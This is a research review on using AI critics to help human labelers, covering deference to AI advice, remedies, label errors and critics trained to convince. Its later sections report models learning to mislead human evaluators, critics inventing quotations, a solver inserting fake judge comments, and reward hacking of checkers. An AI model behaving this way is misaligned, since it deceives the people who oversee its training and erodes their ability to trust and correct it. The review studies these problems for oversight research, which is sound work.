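Xu and colleagues also showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. They analyzed 122 questions on which the model was unsure, and its main answer was wrong on 76. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People given the more detailed advice in the used-car experiment followed it at similar rates.

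The 61% doesn't mean that the suggestions made people less accurate. When the main answer was wrong, most people would have got the question wrong anyway. Only 19.3% of answers were right without the suggestions, compared with 24.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who adopted a suggestion in these cases were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. The suggestions clearly helped only when the main answer was right, raising accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. They passed on the model's correct answers but did little to help people catch its mistakes, which is an overseer's job.

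### Changing how people work with the AI

#### Judging first

The simplest remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite research, including work by Buçinca and colleagues, that found this can reduce overreliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies gave an estimate before seeing the model's answer, and they still moved toward its wrong answers. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so deference might have been greater without this step.

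A labeler who judges the work before seeing a critique may reject true critiques as well as false ones, because she has a judgment to defend. If judging first lowered her acceptance of false critiques from 60% to 40% and of true ones from 80% to 60%, she would defer less but be no better at telling them apart. This would look like a success in an experiment that used only false critiques.

#### An AI that sometimes abstains

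A critic could also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. That would keep some bad critiques from people, but it could also change how they treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this second effect with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. Each time, people chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The AI gave one group advice every time, but twice showed the other group "No advice available" instead. Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

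Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted the final advice if their AI had earlier abstained from giving advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the tasks less mentally demanding when the AI abstained. Constant advice seems to have tired them, and the breaks seem to have kept them open to advice.

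The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment measured how willing people were to accept good advice, not how well they rejected bad advice. If abstention makes confident people more receptive in general, they may also accept more of the critic's remaining mistakes. The AI also abstained at random. A critic that abstained when it was unsure would make fewer mistakes, which could matter more than any change in how receptive its readers are.

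#### Hiding the source

A developer who removes the AI label from a critique can remove only the deference that the label causes. The Greek teachers left much of a wrong mark in place even when they thought a colleague had given it, so hiding the AI's involvement would have solved little of their problem. Removing the label would also stop labelers from taking extra care with an AI critic that they know often invents bugs.

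#### Planting false critiques

A developer could find out who defers by mixing known false critiques in with the real ones, much as researchers plant bugs in code. The developer could then measure how often each labeler accepts true critiques and how often she accepts false ones. Measuring an individual takes many planted critiques, because if a labeler accepts 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The developer would also have to keep labelers' marks on the planted critiques out of the training data.

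Planted errors may not make people more careful. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people did on the remaining seven. But participants had to notice the early errors themselves. A developer who told labelers afterwards which critiques had been false might get a different result.

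#### Training, pay and effort

Instructions alone don't seem to be enough. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, but they still did worse than the model. Since everyone received the same advice, the study can't show whether it helped. Jain and colleagues cite work by Pinski and colleagues on teaching people what they and the AI are each good at, which may be more useful than a general warning that the AI can be wrong. Jain and colleagues' own raters had such warnings in several places and still made mistakes by following the AI's full output.

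Bonuses have done little in these experiments. Beck and colleagues offered some people 75 pence if they finished in the most accurate 10%, which had no meaningful effect, but the bonus was small and most people couldn't win it. Recchia and colleagues offered a much larger bonus of $15 in their second study, but they also changed the instructions in other ways, so the bonus's effect is unclear.

People can defer more to an AI when disagreeing takes more effort. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy was about the same as other participants' once the researchers adjusted for other differences. A review tool may also encourage deference if labelers must explain why they dismissed a comment but can accept one with a click. Asking for a short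 reason in both cases would remove this difference in effort, but it would also slow labelers down.

#### Choosing more skeptical labelers

A week before the task, 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers had no survey answers for the other 56% of participants. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the skeptics may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already knew about AI's mistakes.

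Whether it helps to select skeptics as labelers depends on how often the critic is wrong. The skeptics also rejected more of the correct figures, and four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favored skepticism. Suppose a skeptic rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 65% and 20%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the skeptic is right 75% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in ten is wrong, the skeptic is still right 75% of the time, but the enthusiast's rate rises to 78.5%.

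### When the critic finds nothing

People can also defer to a critic when it makes no comment, by assuming that the answer has no flaws. Trębacz and colleagues warn about this false confidence. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed, and a labeler working alone would miss 10 of them. A critic correctly flags eight and makes no false comments. If the labeler accepts its comments and checks the remaining answers as carefully as before, she will miss about six flaws. If she stops checking answers without comments, she will miss 12, two more than she would have missed without the critic.

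An experiment with an automatic grader shows how people treat undeserved approval. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students described in plain English what pieces of Python code did, and a grader marked each description right or wrong. To produce enough errors, the researchers had some problems always marked right and others always marked wrong. Students then saw model answers whatever their mark. Of the students in the analysis, 29 did this in an interview and 36 in an online survey. The table shows how often they thought the grader had made a mistake:

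| The student's answer and its mark | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, marked wrong | 78% | 53% |
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 32% | 23% |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 32% | 4% |
| Right answer, marked right | 2% | 0% |

Students disputed many of the AI grader's undeserved bad marks but left most of its undeserved good ones unchallenged, even though they could compare their answers with model answers. Li and colleagues found that many students skimmed or skipped the model answers once they had been marked right. Some also seemed unwilling to admit that an answer was wrong after the grader had marked it right. Stronger students were worse at spotting undeserved good marks, perhaps because they were more confident in their answers.

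The 4% is probably too low, because students in the survey had to press a button to report a mistake, and 17 of the 36 later admitted that they hadn't reported every one they noticed. The interviewers asked students directly whether each answer was right, which may also have made them think harder. If so, a developer could ask labelers to judge for themselves whether some of the answers the critic didn't flag are right.

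Undeserved approval also harmed learning. Students who had answered a problem wrong but been marked right solved a slightly changed version 28% of the time in interviews and 10% of the time in the survey. Those whom the grader had correctly marked wrong solved it 37% and 32% of the time. The researchers couldn't choose who gave wrong answers, but they reached the same conclusion after adjusting for differences between students and problems. Similarly, if nobody tells a labeler about the faulty path test, she may miss the next one too.

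A critic's silence may mean that it approves, that it abstained, or that it never looked for a particular kind of fault. An explicit message, like "No advice available" in the financial experiment, would at least distinguish abstaining from approving.

Xu and colleagues found an extreme case of an AI missing the issue that people were meant to judge. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered most of them itself and passed those it was unsure about to people. In one case, participants were supposed to judge whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously in a conversation where it secretly tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The model split this into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, so nobody had to consider the tutor's behavior. This method got every deception case in the test wrong.

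### Does a checkable fault invite less deference?

Most of this evidence concerns verdicts, suggested answers and marks. A critique that identifies a particular fault gives people something to check, so they might defer to it less.

Some results suggest that people catch wrong AI help more often when it is easier to check. Beck and colleagues included different kinds of error in the AI's figures. People caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% when finding the error required understanding the rules for what counted. Xu and colleagues likewise concluded from reading individual cases that suggestions helped most when they made the answer easier to verify, for instance by narrowing a long text to one idea to look for. On tedious problems, people were more likely to use a wrong suggestion as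 a shortcut.

But the 31% may reflect ignorance as much as deference. On another table in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the AI's figure was right but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. People who can't check claims accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. Each kind of error also appeared on only a few tables, so some of the differences may come from the tables themselves.

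There are also reasons to expect people to defer more to a specific critique. Detail can be persuasive, and raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments relied on the AI most when its judgment came with reasoning and evidence. A reader may also check the wrong thing. Suppose the critic objects that line 12 only tests whether the path begins with the folder's name. The function is in fact safe, because line 9 has already added a slash to that name, and the path to a file in "/safedir-old" doesn't begin with "/safedir/". A labeler who looks at line 12 will find the test that the critic described, and may accept the false critique with more confidence than if she had checked nothing. The freelancers seem to have made this mistake when they found support for parts of a wrong answer.

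True critiques are also easier to confirm than false ones are to refute. If the critic correctly says that the function opens a file in "/safedir-old", one test can confirm it. If the critic wrongly warns that the function might fail under heavy load, the labeler can run a test without problems and still not be sure that the next test would pass. A cautious labeler may then accept the critique to be safe.

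Pointing to a fault therefore helps only if readers can check it directly and take the time to do so. "A file in '/safedir-old' will pass this check" is a better comment than "line 12 is insecure" because it states what should happen if the critic is right. The evidence-only results suggest going further and giving labelers the line and a test to run, without the critic's verdict. Nobody in these experiments tried that with code, and it may not carry over, because labelers can infer that something is wrong with a line from the fact that a critic picked it out, whereas raters who read a quotation from a website still had to decide what it meant.

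Checking each fault also doesn't protect people from being influenced by which faults the critic mentions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* describes a small trial in which four people rated a rejected conference paper after reading the same ChatGPT critique of it, which gave no score. Two of them never opened the paper. The four gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four near the borderline. But the trial involved only one paper, and the raters were not the original reviewers, so it can illustrate anchoring but doesn't show that it occurred.

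## How accepted and rejected critiques change training labels

When a labeler accepts or dismisses a critique, her decision becomes a label, and a developer may train a model on it. If she wrongly dismisses the comment on line 12, training will reward code with a security hole. If she wrongly accepts a complaint about a sound function, training will penalize good code. The case for giving labelers an AI critic rests on four premises:

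1. Critics find errors that labelers miss.
2. Labelers accept true critiques.
3. Labelers reject enough false critiques.
4. The mistakes that remain don't form a pattern that training amplifies.

If all four hold, the labels improve, and so do the models trained on them. McAleese and colleagues describe how one could test the whole argument by training some models on labels collected with a critic and others on labels collected without one, then comparing the code they write. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

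### An invented example

Suppose labelers mark 1,000 answers as sound or flawed, and 200 of the answers are flawed. Working alone, the labelers miss 120 flaws and wrongly fault 40 sound answers, which makes 160 errors. A critic then flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones, independently of what the labelers noticed. Its flags include 96 of the 120 flawed answers that the labelers missed and 152 of the 760 sound answers that they correctly passed. If they accept a share *t* of these new true flags and a share *f* of the new false ones, the number of errors becomes

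160 − 96t + 152f.

A better critic that flags only 10% of sound answers would raise 76 new false flags, so the last term would be 76f. The table shows the number of errors with each critic:

| What labelers accept | Critic flags 20% of sound answers | Critic flags 10% of sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| No new flags | 160 | 160 |
| 30% of all new flags | 177 | 154 |
| All new flags | 216 | 140 |
| 70% of true flags and 20% of false ones | 123 | 108 |

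Labelers who distrust all flags equally and accept only 30% of them still make more errors with the poor critic than they would without it. With the better critic, they remove only six errors instead of 20. Selective labelers do well with either critic.

Half of the poor critic's flags are right overall, but only 39% of its new flags are, because the labelers had already found many of the flaws. A developer who measures the critic's precision on all answers will therefore overestimate how often it is right when it disagrees with a labeler.

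The example assumes that labelers check unflagged answers as carefully as before and never withdraw a fault they found because the critic didn't flag it. It counts a flag as true if the answer is flawed, even if the critique names the wrong fault. It also treats a missed flaw and a wrongly faulted answer as equally harmful. If a missed flaw does more than about 1.6 times as much harm, accepting every flag from the poor critic is worthwhile, because it cuts missed flaws from 120 to 24 while raising wrongly faulted answers from 40 to 192.

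Researchers disagree about whether wrongful approvals or wrongful rejections do more harm in training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A study of code generation fits this view. It is one of 58 that Gupta and Joshi (2026) review in *Checking the Checkers*, which covers errors in the automatic checks used to train models. With errors that should have weakened training equally, a model scored 14.6 when they were mostly wrongful approvals and 16.0 when they were mostly wrongful rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an experiment with school mathematics problems in which wrongful rejections did more damage.

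### Finding what labelers miss

The experiments with planted flaws support the first premise, since labelers found more of the flaws when they had an AI critic. A critic helps less if it mostly flags flaws that labelers would have found anyway. In the example, labelers caught only 80 flaws without the critic, so at least 80 of its 160 true flags must be new. But a critic that flagged only 40% of the flaws might flag exactly the 80 that labelers had caught and add nothing.

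Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested when a critic helps a judge. They had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. The critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in those three pairings, and about as good in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models.

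A critic that helps today may help less with the next model. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. One reason, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is that training tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Adding more critics may not help much, because models often make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading AI judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

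The best reply is that developers can improve the critic along with the model it checks. The critic also doesn't have to catch most flaws to be useful, as long as it catches some that labelers miss and its false flags don't outweigh the benefit.

### Telling true critiques from false ones

The poor critic reduces labelers' errors only if they accept true flags at least 1.6 times as often as false ones. People often aren't that selective. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people adopted 77% of GPT-5-mini's suggested answers when they were correct and 61% when they were wrong. If labelers accepted true and false flags at those rates, they would make about 179 errors with the poor critic and 132 with the better one, though they might be more selective with critiques they can check.

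People may do better when they hear both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. Some then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others had a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned statement, which was true in some runs and false in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

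The second result suggests that people couldn't tell when a lone adviser was wrong. It is weaker evidence that debate works better, because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could also be chance, since the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people.

The successful judges in Elasky and colleagues' study met the third premise more clearly. With a critic, their approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less themselves once a critic was added, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to verify.

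The information shown with an AI's verdict may also affect whether people check it. On sentences the AI had misjudged, raters' accuracy fell when Jain and colleagues showed them the AI's overall judgment with a confidence score, but did not fall significantly when they showed the judgment alone.

If labelers accept too many false critiques, a developer can compensate by improving the critic. In the example, accepting every critique made the labels worse at first, but it improved them once the critic's rate of false flags was halved.

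### Random and consistent errors

The number of errors can be a misleading guide to how useful labels are for training. Training also depends on how differently the labels treat sound and flawed answers, which can be measured as

share of sound answers approved − share of flawed answers approved.

Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the training signal by this gap in a common method that compares each answer with others to the same question. For the poor critic in the example, the figures are:

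| | Sound answers approved | Flawed answers approved | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers alone | 95% | 60% | 35 |
| All new flags accepted | 76% | 12% | 64 |
| 70% of true and 20% of false flags accepted | 91% | 26% | 65 |

Accepting every critique raises the number of errors from 160 to 216 but nearly doubles the gap. There are four times as many sound answers as flawed ones, so wrongly faulting one sound answer narrows the gap only a quarter as much as missing one flawed answer. By this measure, the labelers in the example would improve training even by accepting every critique, as long as the critic flagged flawed answers more than about 1.6 times as often as sound ones. But this holds only if the errors are random, so that, for example, no particular kind of sound answer is more likely to be wrongly faulted. The argument for critics therefore depends heavily on the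 fourth premise.

#### Why random errors cancel

Each batch of scored answers shifts a model's parameters. Random errors in the scores push the parameters in many directions and mostly cancel, while consistent errors push them the same way and add up. Similarly, someone who takes 100 steps in random directions ends up about ten steps from where she started, instead of the 100 she would cover by walking straight.

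Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this in language models trained on mathematics problems. If a share ε of right-or-wrong labels is flipped at random, the average push becomes

(1 − 2ε) × push from correct labels.

Flipping 30% of labels at random leaves the training push 40% as strong but in the same direction. The researchers confirmed that the direction held at random flip rates of up to 30%. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction was lost. Collecting more labels would average out the random errors but not those produced by the rule.

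Whole training runs show a similar contrast between random and systematic errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another experiment, a checker rewarded incorrect answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to trigger this error, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Random errors can still do serious damage, since a different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

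#### How training amplifies a small bias

A consistent error can start small. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of two equally good responses, where a bias makes raters choose one of them 53% of the time instead of 50%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that response gets a score about 0.12 higher. Many versions of RLHF also penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior. If β is the weight of that penalty, training to the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of writing response A instead of response B by

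e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If a model originally wrote the two responses equally often, training it on the raters' slight preference with a β of 0.05 would lead it to write the favored one about 92% of the time.

As a model changes, it may also produce more of the cases that people misjudge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, raises this problem with AI debate. People might be wrong about only a small share of the questions they normally see, but trained debaters could steer them toward those questions.

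#### Which patterns a critic could create

A single critic may comment on every labeler's work. If it wrongly criticizes an unusual but correct way of writing code, every labeler who believes it will make the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones that make training worse.

Rejected critiques can create a pattern too. If labelers always dismissed comments about folders like "/safedir-old" as far-fetched, training would reward the faulty path test every time. Consistently dismissing a valid complaint is probably more dangerous than consistently accepting a false one, because a model can often avoid a false complaint by writing a different answer that is also sound. In one mathematics experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a checker's wrongful rejections lowered the final score only from 54.5 to 51.8.

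Even without a critic, labelers have consistent biases, such as favoring confident wrong answers, so a critic could still make their errors less harmful overall. Some consistent errors also do little damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematically shifting the ratings used to train a reward model barely affected its performance. If a critic made every labeler rate every answer one point lower, their rankings would stay the same, but the rankings would change if it made labelers harsher toward only one kind of sound answer.

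### Critics trained to convince

Training the critic itself through RLHF can make it better at convincing people as well as at finding faults. Labelers can't always tell whether a critique is true, so they may rate a convincing false critique as highly as a true one. In the example, a poor critic that convinced labelers of everything would have a perfect acceptance rate, but the labelers would make 216 errors.

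The best-known experiment on this incentive, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained models to answer questions about long stories and write programs, not to criticize answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes for each program. They approved more of the models' work after training, although it was barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

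A later reanalysis weakens this evidence considerably. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* points out that the training setup cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model didn't see the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When the reanalysts fixed these problems in one of the story experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

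*Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a version of the reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they hid the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, which makes the experiment more relevant to labelers who can't verify a critique than to those who can. But even when the reanalysts recreated this lack of information, the newer model did not become less accurate as its reward rose, so the original result may not be typical.

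#### Newer evidence from critics

Critics trained directly in recent experiments tend to exploit whatever the reward leaves out. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics that were rewarded when a second model used their critiques to correct a wrong answer. These critics became more aggressive, which increased the risk that the second model would change right answers to wrong ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for covering as many of the points in human critiques as possible. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark performance fell. Rewards like these could turn the better critic in the example into the poor one.

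Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the closest test of the whole loop in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, while a weaker model acted as judge. If the judge gave a solution a score of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*, so the critic scored higher when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

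The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions. These critics often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, when they behaved just like critics told to argue against every solution. They pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, the critic routinely made up quotations. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote much longer critiques and won almost every time.

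Even so, training with this critic worked better than training without one, once the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when they rewarded correct final answers directly. Accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued, whereas without one it declined as the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. The best reply to the worry about convincing critics is that a critic with a bad incentive can still be useful if the judge can check some of its claims and the solver would otherwise go unchallenged.

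The judge was a model, and people may be easier or harder to fool. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. When one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases, people's choices shifted toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rhetoric that swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary test. Training on approval would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way, but over many more rounds.

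A critic can also fail to become persuasive enough. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognize correct solutions when trained to do that instead. A critic that knows an answer is wrong may still fail to persuade a judge of it.

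CriticGPT's training limited the reward for critiques that were convincing but inaccurate, because contractors rated most of them on code with a known, planted bug. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs performed much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about which critiques were better when they had no known bug to check them against. Even with planted bugs, a critic can still be rewarded for a false claim about another line if the contractor believes it. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models naturally make, so a critic could learn to be accurate about planted bugs but only convincing about other mistakes.
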